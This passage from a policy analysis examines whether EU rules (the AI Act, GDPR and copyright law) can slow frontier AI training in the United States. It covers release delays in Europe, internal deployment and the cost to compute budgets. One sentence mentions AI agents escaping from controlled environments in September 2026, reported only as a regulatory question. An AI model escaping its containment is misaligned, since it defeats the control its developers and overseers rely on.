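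Notification is simpler. The Commission wants the developer to estimate its training compute before the large run starts, so the two-week deadline for notifying it can begin before training does. If the estimate is below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must keep tracking its compute use in case the model passes the threshold later. The 90-day run assumed in the previous section, at about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would pass the threshold in less than a day, so its developer would certainly have known in advance.

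The notice must give the compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it. The developer can train without waiting for an answer. If it argues that its model poses no systemic risk, its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. A developer that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk without a notice.

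More developers will have to send this notice as training runs grow. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice goes further by committing signatories to assess systemic risks along the whole model lifecycle, with lighter tests at chosen points during development, such as after a certain amount of training compute or time. Measure 4.2, which Pistillo quotes, allows signatories to proceed with "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" of a model only if they find the risks acceptable.

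Measure 4.2 of the Code of Practice is the clearest basis in the European rules for stopping a training run. If tests halfway through showed an unacceptable risk, a developer that had signed the Code would have to reduce the risk before continuing. But signing is voluntary, and the developer writes the criteria and judges the results. Large developers also have their own safety policies that may require a pause in the same situation, so if one did pause, it would be hard to tell whether the Code was the reason.

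EU copyright law affects the training data. Since 2019, it has let companies copy works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has reserved the rights, for instance through machine-readable instructions on a website. Article 53 of the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. Recital 106 says this obligation applies wherever the copying for training took place. The stated reason is that a developer should not gain an advantage in the EU by training under laxer rules abroad.

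For a developer in Texas, this means leaving out works whose European owners have objected, even if American law would let it use them. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, mentions concern that the rules for general-purpose models extend copyright law beyond the EU's borders. Pistillo notes from the case law that a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. Article 53 does not mention where the training took place, so a court could read the duty more narrowly than Recital 106 describes it.

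If the developer filters its data before the training run, the copyright duty changes what goes into the model but doesn't delay the start of the run. A developer that discovers a copyright problem after training would have to choose between a delay and staying out of the EU, because removing a work's influence from a finished model is difficult and training again is expensive. The developer must also prepare a public summary of the training data, but this is paperwork.

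### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission alone enforces Chapter V. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or have independent experts do so, and require access to the model through an API or to its source code. Article 93 lets it ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

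These powers concern a model's place on the EU market, and none expressly allows the Commission to halt a training run. The closest is the power to request that a developer reduce a serious risk. The Commission might try to use that power against further training of a model already on sale in Europe, though it has not tested this. The developer could then withdraw the model from the EU and continue training in Texas. It would remain liable for earlier breaches, but the Commission would have little power over what it did next.

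The strength of these powers thus depends on how much the developer values its European sales. This varies between companies and can change over time, for example if a developer's revenue grows faster in the United States than in Europe.

### Whether the AI Act covers internal use

OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Pistillo also cites an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI systems, that the best internal models are on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. If European rules required a full assessment before internal use, they could slow staff who use these models to develop the next one, even if the release date in Europe did not matter to the developer.

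Pistillo considers the question open but finds the arguments for coverage stronger than those against it. Suppose an American developer gives an unreleased coding agent to all its engineers, including some in Dublin. The agent is an AI system, and the AI Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". The Dublin engineers' use arguably counts. Under Recital 97, a developer that puts its own system into service also places the model inside it on the market. Chapter V would then apply to the model before any customer had access to it.

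Pistillo also finds two ways the rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, could apply. The developer might be a deployer located in the EU under Article 2(1)(b), because its staff in Dublin use the agent. If engineers in Texas used the agent and sent only the results to Dublin, the developer might come under Article 2(1)(c), because its staff would use the output in the EU.

A broader argument is that "placing on the market" itself includes use in the developer's own business. Pistillo cites the EU's regulation on products linked to deforestation, which defines commercial activity to include such use, and the Commission's guidelines, which list some internal uses among their examples. He finds this argument less convincing because it would leave hardly any difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

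The main counterargument comes from the wording of Article 2(1)(a), which covers AI systems that are placed on the market or put into service, but general-purpose models only when they are placed on the market. Lawmakers could have added internal use of models but did not. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Pistillo replies that excluding internal models would be odd, because the AI Act would then cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on the most capable ones.

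The scientific research exemption could also apply, depending on whether research to improve AI counts as scientific. Pistillo compares the AI Act with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats small laboratory studies more leniently than product development. By analogy, he would exempt models that researchers build to study deception or the inner workings of neural networks, but not systems that make chips more efficient or repair weaknesses in a reinforcement learning setup. He acknowledges that size is a doubtful criterion, since even a project as large as the Large Hadron Collider is scientific, and that general research often ends up in products.

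Pistillo's argument from Recital 97 is plausible, but it depends on a court giving a recital great weight and on some connection to the EU. A developer could avoid that connection by keeping unreleased models away from its staff in EU countries. This would hamper engineers in Dublin, but it would delay those in Texas only if essential researchers worked in the EU. Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, outside the EU.

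Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, also think the AI Act appears to cover internal use, but they doubt that regulators could supervise it well. They found the boundary between exempt research and regulated use unclear. Internal models change continuously, while the rules call for a new assessment after a "material" change, and the developer decides which changes are material. Regulators also depend on the developer for information, because hardly anyone outside the company sees an internal model, whereas customers and journalists can examine a public chatbot. The Code requires a detailed report when a developer places a model on the market, but for internal systems the main document is a general description of the developer's safety procedures.

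These gaps make it less likely that the AI Act slows internal work. Even if the Court of Justice adopted Pistillo's reading, the Commission might not learn that an American developer had given its staff a new model, or how much the model had changed since the last assessment.

Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, read the law more narrowly in September 2026, after AI agents escaped from controlled environments. He argued that the AI Act generally does not apply to internal research models or to testing before release, so it may not cover such escapes. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms and search engines, does not cover them if the model is not part of the platform's service.

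Huijts's argument is strong where a developer is only testing a model, because Article 2(8) explicitly names testing. An agent's escape onto the internet hardly counts as testing in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) does not cover, because the AI Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. His argument is weaker if staff already use the model for ordinary work, or if the incident involves a model that the developer also sells in Europe. Kwon and Casper note that the Code's duty to report serious incidents applies across the model's whole lifecycle.

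### Laws that depend on data or on copying

The GDPR can apply to training even when no model is on sale in Europe. Under Article 3, a company with an establishment in the EU must comply when it processes personal data in the context of that establishment's activities, even if its computers are in Texas. A company without one must comply if the processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behavior there. Collecting web pages that contain personal data and training a model on them both count as processing.

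European courts and regulators have interpreted these connections broadly. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice applied the GDPR's predecessor to Google's search engine because a Spanish subsidiary sold the advertising that made it profitable. A developer that trains in Texas and sells subscriptions through an office in Dublin might be in a similar position. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have also fined Clearview AI, an American face recognition company without an EU office, for building a database from photographs on the web. Clearview disputed their jurisdiction, which shows how hard it is to enforce the GDPR against a company with no business in Europe.

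A data protection regulator can prohibit particular uses of personal data, including training, which gives the GDPR a more direct effect on training than the AI Act has. But the developer could usually continue training with other data after such an order. The Irish regulator's case against X, for example, removed some of X's training data but did not end the training of Grok.

Copyright law traditionally depends on where someone makes a copy. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty, which licenses photographs, sued the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, alleging that it had trained the model on millions of Getty's pictures without permission. Getty dropped this claim, an important part of its case, during the High Court trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom.

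Getty also argued that the finished model was unlawful in Britain wherever Stability had trained it. UK law forbids importing or dealing in an "infringing copy", which includes an article made abroad that would have infringed copyright if made in the UK. On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument. She accepted that an article can be intangible, as software is, but found that the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs and so was not a copy of them. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, over its watermarks in some generated images. In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on infringing copies, so the Court of Appeal may since have changed that part of the ruling.

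A week after the London ruling, a Munich court reached a different result on a similar question. In a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society, it held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. If higher courts agree, a model could infringe copyright in Europe even if its developer trained it in Texas. Liability would arise from offering the model in Europe, and the developer could avoid that liability by licensing the lyrics, preventing the model from memorising them or staying out of the market.

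### One model trained in Texas

If an American developer trains a frontier model in Texas, never offers it in the EU, and has no staff in the EU using it, Chapter V of the AI Act does not apply. The developer need not notify the Commission or adopt a European copyright policy for that model. If the developer's terms clearly exclude the EU but another company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The GDPR may still apply to the training data, particularly if the developer has an office in the EU or sells other products there.

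Now suppose that the developer uses the model internally for several months and then releases it in Europe. In this example, the developer planned the release from the beginning and signed the Code, and the training run will use 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The next table adds the European duties to Model A's invented timeline from the first section.

| Week | What happens | What European rules require |
|---|---|---|
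| −8 | Developer fixes the size of the run | Estimate the compute and notify the Commission within two weeks |
| 0 | Pre-training starts | Apply the copyright policy, assess risks and secure the model |
| 14 | Post-training starts | Continue the assessment, with tests at the chosen points |
| 20 | Internal use starts | Continue the assessment; full duties disputed if EU staff have access |
| 28 | Release in the United States | Continue the assessment |
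| 38 | Release in the EU | Have the documentation, data summary, model report and EU representative ready |

Most of the duties in this timeline don't change the training dates, but under Measure 4.2 the developer would have to interrupt the run if it found an unacceptable risk. The dispute over internal use would affect staff in the EU from week 20. To avoid the dispute, the developer would have to make those staff wait until week 38 to use the model, while their colleagues in Texas could use it as planned.

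A developer that had not originally planned to sell in Europe might not have notified the Commission or tested the model at the right points, and its training data might include works whose owners had reserved their rights. It could prepare some of the documents later, but it could run the missed tests on earlier versions only if it had saved them. Since the training would already be complete, the developer would most likely release the model late in Europe or not at all.

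In the remaining case, the developer sells only in the United States, but an American customer uses its chatbot to write an advertisement and publishes it in Germany. Article 2(1)(c) could then apply, because someone is using the chatbot's output in the EU. Slaughter and May warn that a single piece of content shared on social media in the EU could be enough. Lawmakers included the provision partly to stop companies from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back only the results, but its wording covers much more.

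The Commission has since said in its transparency guidelines that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in Europe should not be enough on its own for the law to apply. Slaughter and May find this helpful but incomplete, because developers still don't know how to prove that they did not foresee or authorise the use. Forbidding European use in the terms of service may not be enough.

Even if Article 2(1)(c) applies, it covers the chatbot as an AI system and does not by itself place the underlying model on the EU market. The developer might have to mark the text as AI-generated, but it would not have to notify the Commission of its training compute or assess the training run for systemic risk. Slaughter and May point out that some solutions have to be built into the model itself, because running a separate version for each region takes a lot of computing capacity. The developer might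 therefore change how the model writes for American customers as well. That would add engineering work late in development but would not require the developer to postpone pre-training.

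## Count the late releases in Europe and find their causes

European law applies to American developers mostly through the European market, so its effects should appear first in their release dates there. Delays are fairly easy to measure because release dates are public, but one also has to find the cause of each.

### A count of 375 releases

The broadest count comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI counted the models that came to the EU or the UK later than to the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely main cause of each delay or non-release.

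| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Share of Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay of a model while it ranked as the world's best | 71 days, once, for the web app only | none |

The study examines the causes of 68 delays and non-releases, but it seems to count a model twice if it was late in both the EU and the UK. 68 is 18% of 375, which is more than the share for either market, while the EU's 11% (about 41 cases) and the UK's 7% (about 26) add up to roughly 68. Allowing for rounding, the EU had between 40 and 43 cases and the UK between 25 and 28. If every model that was late in the UK was also late in the EU, only 40 or so different models were involved.

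GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, or 82%. Nine others had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing capacity, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The remaining three are in neither group, presumably because their causes were unclear. If regulation caused those three too, its share would rise to 87%. Each of the 375 models could have been late in two markets, so the 56 cases attributed to regulation are about 7.5% of the 750 possible delays.

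Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially its application to training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video met more obstacles than models that handle only text. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked a release. This is a weak test of the AI Act because the duties for general-purpose models applied during only ten of the 96 months studied, and the Commission could not yet impose fines. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create barriers later.

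GovAI thinks the EU and the UK differ, despite their very similar data protection laws, because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models. That is plausible, but the difference is only 12 to 18 cases, and some of it could have other causes. For example, a company might release a product in Britain before Poland because the product works only in English.

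Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. By then they had larger legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and regulators had explained more of what they expected.

Clearer rules can still mean more work for developers. Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* describes positions published by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, after it examined ten of the largest developers. Developers must document a legal ground for using personal data in training and give people effective ways to object, however complex the model is. Data protection law may also apply to a trained model itself if someone could extract personal data from it.

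All these percentages are shares of releases, so they don't measure how long a delay lasted or how capable the model was. A minor model counts as much as a flagship, and a ten-week delay counts as much as never releasing the model in Europe.

### Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024. For a time it ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Whether it came late to Europe depends on which product one counts.

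| Product | Delay after the US release |
|---|---|
| Web app in the EU | 71 days |
| API in the EU | 0 days |
| Web app and API in the UK | 0 days |

A company in Lyon could build a product on Opus on the first day through the API, the paid interface for programmers, and its customers could use the model through that product. A student in the same city could not open Anthropic's own app until 14 May. Consumers therefore waited 71 days for the app, while European businesses that wanted to build on the best model available had no delay.

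We can also learn little about Opus itself from the 71 days. Anthropic had not opened its web app in the EU for its earlier models either, so the 71 days only measure how long the app stayed closed there after Opus appeared.

On 20 June 2024, 37 days after the app opened in the EU, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat Opus on most of the tests the company published. Since it takes months to train and test such a model, Anthropic must have been working on Sonnet while Europeans waited for Opus. The wait did not require anyone to stop training, though the European launch may still have taken some of the company's time.

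### Meta's withheld models

Meta's high rate comes partly from its decision to withhold some models from the EU. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), Meta said in June 2024 that it could not bring upgrades of its Llama AI product to Europe for the time being. It attributed the delay to GDPR compliance; the Irish Data Protection Commission was scrutinising the company at the time. A month later, Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because European regulation was, it said, unpredictable.

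Meta kept to this when it released the image models of Llama 3.2 in September 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. Anyone could find copies of the files online, but the licence gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Meta did let Europeans use products that other companies had built on these models, and it continued to offer text-only models in the EU. A non-release can therefore mean that a German company may not run or modify a model, although its employees may use it in an American product.

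Legal uncertainty seems to have mattered as much as prohibition, since Meta started training on EU users' public data without any amendment to the GDPR. By June 2025 the training was under way, and a German court and the Irish regulator had both found it lawful, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2025).

### Products and features

GovAI's dataset covers language models, but many complaints about AI arriving late in Europe are about products with a model built in. Different laws matter for these products.

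| Product | Where | Interruption or delay | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy | About 4 weeks in 2023 | GDPR |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | EU | About 4 weeks in 2024 | AI Act |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | EU | About 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| Google's AI Overviews | First EU countries | About 10 months | Mainly the Digital Markets Act |

The Italian case is the clearest because a regulator acted first. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority objected that OpenAI had shown no legal ground for collecting personal data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April after adding an age check, fuller privacy information and a form that let people object to their data being used in training, none of which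 required a new model.

The evidence that the AI Act delayed a release is weakest for ChatGPT's voice mode. The press pointed to Article 5, which bans AI systems that infer emotions. Taylor Wessing notes that this ban covers only workplaces and education, so its connection to a consumer feature was unclear. OpenAI announced the feature for the whole EU on 22 October 2024, more than three months before the ban began to apply. If the AI Act caused the delay, it was because OpenAI was cautious about a rule that did not yet apply.

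Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from iPhones in the EU. It argued that the Digital Markets Act's requirement to work with rival products could endanger users' privacy and security. The features reached iPhones in the US in October 2024 and in the EU at the end of March 2025. Macs in the EU had them from October 2024 if the user set the language to American English. The Commission had designated the iPhone's operating system under the Act but not the Mac's, so the earlier Mac release supports Apple's claim that the law caused the delay, but it does not prove that the law required one. The law made little difference to the date for German or French speakers, because Apple Intelligence did not work in those languages anywhere until the March 2025 update.

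Google launched AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, in the United States in May 2024 and in several EU countries in March 2025. People usually blame the delay on the Digital Markets Act, which bars Google from favouring its own services in search results. The Act does not apply in the UK, which still waited until August 2024. Google then extended the summaries to more than 100 countries in October. The first EU countries got them about five months after that wider launch and ten months after the American one. Measuring the delay from the American date attributes Google's ordinary country-by-country launch to European law.

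Companies can also withdraw professional applications from the market. An op-ed from the FII Institute, a Saudi non-profit, reports that the American company OpenEvidence withdrew its AI tool for doctors from the EU and the UK, citing regulatory risk.

### The survey behind "nearly 60%"

The op-ed, by two lawyers at DLA Piper, also cites an unnamed survey of over 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported launch delays. The figures match those of a survey that *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) attributes to The App Association, a trade group.

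The App Association commissioned one survey in the EU and the UK and another in the United States, and the 1,000 firms include the American ones. TechnoMetrica's *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) reports the original results for Europe. Between 26 August and 7 September 2025, the polling company questioned 557 owners and senior managers online, all from technology companies with at most 250 employees and less than $35 million in revenue.

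About half of the 557 firms said they develop AI, so the figure of nearly 60% probably comes from around 280 answers. Of these firms, 14% said regulation had significantly delayed product development, 45% said it had caused some delay, and 38% reported no delay. These firms do not train frontier models. Most build products such as analytics tools and chatbots, and 69% rely on OpenAI's models or API. In the American survey, 44% reported delays caused by regulation, so the European figure is only about 15 percentage points higher.

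The same survey found that 60% of all the European firms had experienced delayed access to AI tools, though 46% called the delays minor. The App Association describes the delays as affecting "frontier AI models", but TechnoMetrica refers to AI tools, which could include Apple's iPhone features. Companies delayed or withheld only 11% of models, and the share of firms reporting delays could be higher partly because the survey may have counted other tools and partly because a firm needed to have waited for only one tool to answer yes.

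The App Association's estimate of the cost contains a more serious problem. It calculates that a three-month delay costs an average firm $78,000 in lost savings:

$1.75 million × 3/12 × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 ≈ $78,000

The first number in the formula is a typical firm's annual operating expenses. The factors after the three months are the share of firms that save money with AI, the share that report delays, the share of the savings assumed to depend on delayed models, and an allowance for workarounds. The formula leaves out the size of those savings. TechnoMetrica found a median saving of 8.9% among firms that saved money, and multiplying by this figure reduces the loss to about $7,000.

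Gizmodo's *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Apple supplied more than half of the association's sponsorship revenue in 2020. Apple has its own dispute with the EU over the Digital Markets Act. Apple's involvement is a reason to read the full results, though it doesn't make the firms' answers false. In those results, 61% of the European firms expected regulation to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust, while 16% expected it to slow adoption.

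### Whether companies state the real reason

A company that isn't ready to launch in Europe can gain by blaming the law, especially if it is lobbying to change that law. GovAI's count of 56 regulatory cases may therefore be too high, since it relies on public sources, which depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. But a company gives up customers by staying out of Europe, and some of the explanations have independent support. The Italian order is public, and Apple's different treatment of Macs and iPhones fits its explanation. The count could also be too low, because a company may cite product readiness to avoid a public argument with a regulator. Even if a third of the 56 cases had commercial causes, regulation would still be the main cause of just over half of the 68.

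GovAI's technical reports receive extensive feedback but no formal peer review. Others can check the release dates fairly easily. Identifying the causes takes more judgement, and the researchers present their explanations as tentative.

BEUC, the consumer organisation, objects on different grounds, saying that a delay may be the law working as intended. The Italian case supports this view, since Italians got more information and a way to object before ChatGPT returned. The argument is weaker when the law probably did not cover the delayed feature, as with ChatGPT's voice mode. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that policymakers should consider delayed access when they design and apply AI rules. His position is compatible with BEUC's, because a delay can have real drawbacks and still be worth accepting.

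### American restrictions in 2026

The most abrupt loss of European access in 2026 came from an American order. On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but it considered the weakness minor and said that other companies' models could do the same things.

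Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* reports that the order ended on 30 June, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3* notes that British organisations lost access without notice for eighteen days and that Britain had no part in either decision. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch". The US Commerce Secretary reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

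Most of this interruption doesn't count as a release delay, because Americans lost the models too. Access differed only in the last week or so, when a small group of American cybersecurity firms had regained Mythos 5 and Europeans had not. A study that compares launch dates between markets would therefore miss most of an event that deprived Europeans of a leading model for more than two weeks.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order could therefore have interfered with internal use and with work on the next model, which a delay in Europe does not normally do.

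OpenAI likewise limited GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the US government, at the government's request, and postponed the public launch. Information Matters put the first group at a couple of dozen partners. Developers had already restricted several specialised models, including GPT-5.5 Cyber, to selected organisations. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

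OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, after the period covered by GovAI's data. It is not yet established whether all three reached the EU on the same dates as the United States. The launch announcements are not enough to tell, because OpenAI and Google first gave access to selected customers, so most Americans also had to wait. A fair comparison would start on the day each product became generally available in the United States and would treat the app and the API separately.

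### What a late release does not measure

A model can be released late in Europe without its development having slowed. Claude 3 Opus was already finished when its 71-day European delay began, and Llama 4 was finished when Meta withheld it from the EU. Neither model reached Americans any later because Europeans had to wait or do without. The most common mistake at this step is to treat the 11% of models, or the 71 days for Opus, as a measure of how much European law slows AI development.

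European rules may have affected training even though there were no late releases in early 2026. GovAI's method would miss a model that a developer postponed everywhere, and it does not measure how much money the rules take from a developer's next training run.

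## Estimate what European rules could cost a training budget

A European rule could slow training in the United States by reducing a developer's revenue, taking up its staff's time, imposing fines or restricting its data. The financial costs can be roughly converted into days of delay in frontier development. The examples below mostly use Anthropic, which published its accounts in October and November 2026 because it plans to sell shares to the public.

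### From lost revenue to lost time

Suppose a developer's compute C grows g-fold every year, so that after t years it has C × gᵗ. If it loses a share x of its compute budget every year, it has only (1 − x) × C × gᵗ. It still reaches any given amount of compute, but later, because growth first has to make up the missing share:

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − x)) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A developer whose compute doubles every year falls one year behind if it loses half its budget. The delay stays the same while the developer keeps losing the same share of its budget, and shrinks once the losses stop.

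OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the compute used for frontier training runs grew four- to fivefold, according to Epoch AI, which has little data on the newest runs. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 rose 329% from a year earlier, to 4.3 times as much, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Compute usually grows faster than spending because chips improve. The formula uses growth in compute because a developer that has to wait also gets better chips. The calculations below use g = 5 and, as a slower case, g = 3.

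For revenue, Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, gives an annual rate of $65 billion in July 2026 and estimates $80 billion at the end of October. Suppose that the EU accounts for 15% of $65 billion and that Anthropic loses every sale there for 71 days, as long as Claude 3 Opus was missing from its European web app:

0.15 × $65 billion × 71/365 ≈ $1.9 billion

This is 2.9% of a year's revenue. If the company cuts its compute in the same proportion, x is 0.029. The total revenue doesn't affect the result, because x depends only on the EU's share and the length of the delay.

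| Sales lost | Share of annual revenue | Delay at g = 5 | Delay at g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU subscriptions for 71 days | 0.6% | 1 day | 2 days |
| All EU sales for 71 days | 2.9% | 7 days | 10 days |
| All EU sales, permanently | 15% | 37 days | 54 days |
| All sales outside the United States, permanently | 35% | 98 days | 143 days |

The first row is closest to what happened with Opus, since European businesses could use the API throughout. Subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the row uses the same share for Europe. Even the second row overstates the loss for most late releases, because customers waiting for a new model usually keep paying for the old one.

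### The EU's real share of revenue

The United States made up nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), so all other countries together made up just over a third. The published reports used here don't include the EU's exact share, so the table's last row is based on this upper limit.

The EU produces a little under a third of the world's economic output outside the United States and China. China is excluded because Anthropic does not offer Claude there. If Anthropic's sales outside the United States were proportional to output, the EU would account for about 11% of its total revenue. The assumed 15% share is therefore plausible and perhaps slightly high.

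The share may be rising. In November 2025 Anthropic called Europe, the Middle East and Africa its fastest-growing region, with run-rate revenue more than nine times that of a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich*. But that region includes the United Kingdom and many other non-EU countries.

A region's share of use is a poor estimate of its share of revenue. Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reports Anthropic's statement that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. Foreign customers brought in much less than 80% of revenue, partly because most revenue comes from businesses and many consumers pay little or nothing.

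### What the simple formula leaves out

In the table, a company that loses revenue cuts all its spending by the same proportion, but it might instead protect spending on serving customers and cut research. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $39.5 billion at an annual rate. If half of that goes to research and training, as at OpenAI in 2025, taking the whole $1.9 billion out of this half would cut Anthropic's research compute by 9.6% and put it 23 days behind at g = 5. If it lost the whole EU market and took all of that loss out of research, it would fall about 155 days behind.

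These are severe cases, and they leave out the chips that serve European customers. If 15% of the compute for answering users goes to the EU, a 71-day closure would free about $0.6 billion of compute. Using it for research would cut Anthropic's delay from 23 days to 16. If Anthropic lost the whole EU market, using the freed chips this way would cut the delay from 155 days to 96. Chips bought for answering users may not suit a large pre-training run, but they suit experiments and reinforcement learning, in which a model has to produce many answers. Anthropic could also recover some of the lost revenue by selling the spare capacity to customers elsewhere.

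Investors also pay for much of the training, so a developer with such backing does not have to cancel a training run because $1.9 billion arrives ten weeks late. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). That is more than six times its total revenue from the start of 2023 to that date, since the annual figures in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* add up to $21.3 billion. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13.07 billion, according to the capefearadvisors newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of the company's audited accounts.

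Investors' money protects a training budget less against a permanent loss of European sales than against a short delay. Investors value a company by its expected future sales, which a short delay hardly changes. If Anthropic lost the EU market for good, they might offer less for its shares, and its training budget could shrink by more than one year's European revenue.

Long contracts similarly keep computing power available to Anthropic if it loses European sales, but their fixed payments leave less room for a bad year. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, note that the company must pay for much of its computing power whether it uses it or not. A deal with Amazon worth $110 billion lasts until 2036, while Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes Anthropic's warning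 that slower-than-expected growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of the contract payments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, against $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Losing $1.9 billion would not endanger those payments.

The supply of chips may also limit training more than money does. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying that in the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of short-notice compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. With less money, Anthropic would probably cut this expensive compute first. If it cost twice as much, losing $1.9 billion would remove only as much compute as $950 million buys under a long contract.

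The whole industry could lose an even smaller share of its compute than a single company would. Epoch AI reports that tight supply had raised the price of an hour on an AI chip by about 30% by May 2026. If all frontier developers lost 3% of their revenue, they would bid less for the same chips and the price would fall, but factories would still produce nearly as many chips in the short run. Developers could lose some chips to other buyers, but their total compute would fall by less than 3%. Over several years, lower revenue could mean fewer new factories and data centres, which the formula doesn't include either.

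The formula also counts compute as the only source of progress. If better training methods made each chip three times as useful every year, regardless of the budget, useful compute would grow fifteenfold a year instead of fivefold, and the delays of 7 and 37 days would shrink to 4 and 22. Those shorter delays are too optimistic, because researchers find better methods partly through experiments that need compute.

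Slower growth in compute would lengthen the delay. Epoch expects that within a few years the largest developers will have no chips left to take over from other users, so their compute may then grow more slowly. At g = 2, losing EU sales for 71 days would cause a 16-day delay, and losing the whole EU market would cause an 86-day delay.

All these results are delays to one developer, and they become frontier delays only if its competitors lose as much.

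A 71-day delay in Europe would probably set frontier development back by zero to about two weeks. Losing the EU altogether might set it back by a month or two. For the setback to reach several months, the developer would have to make all its cuts in research and find no replacement money.

The delay caused by lost European sales depends on their share of the developer's current budget. A loss of $1.9 billion is less than three weeks of Anthropic's compute spending in late 2026. The most common mistake at this step is to compare the loss with the price of an old training run. Martens (2024), in *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?*, a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reports that the computing infrastructure for GPT-4 may have cost as much as $800 million in 2023. Comparing the $1.9 billion with that figure would wrongly suggest that the loss means two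 fewer frontier models.

### Compliance costs and staff time

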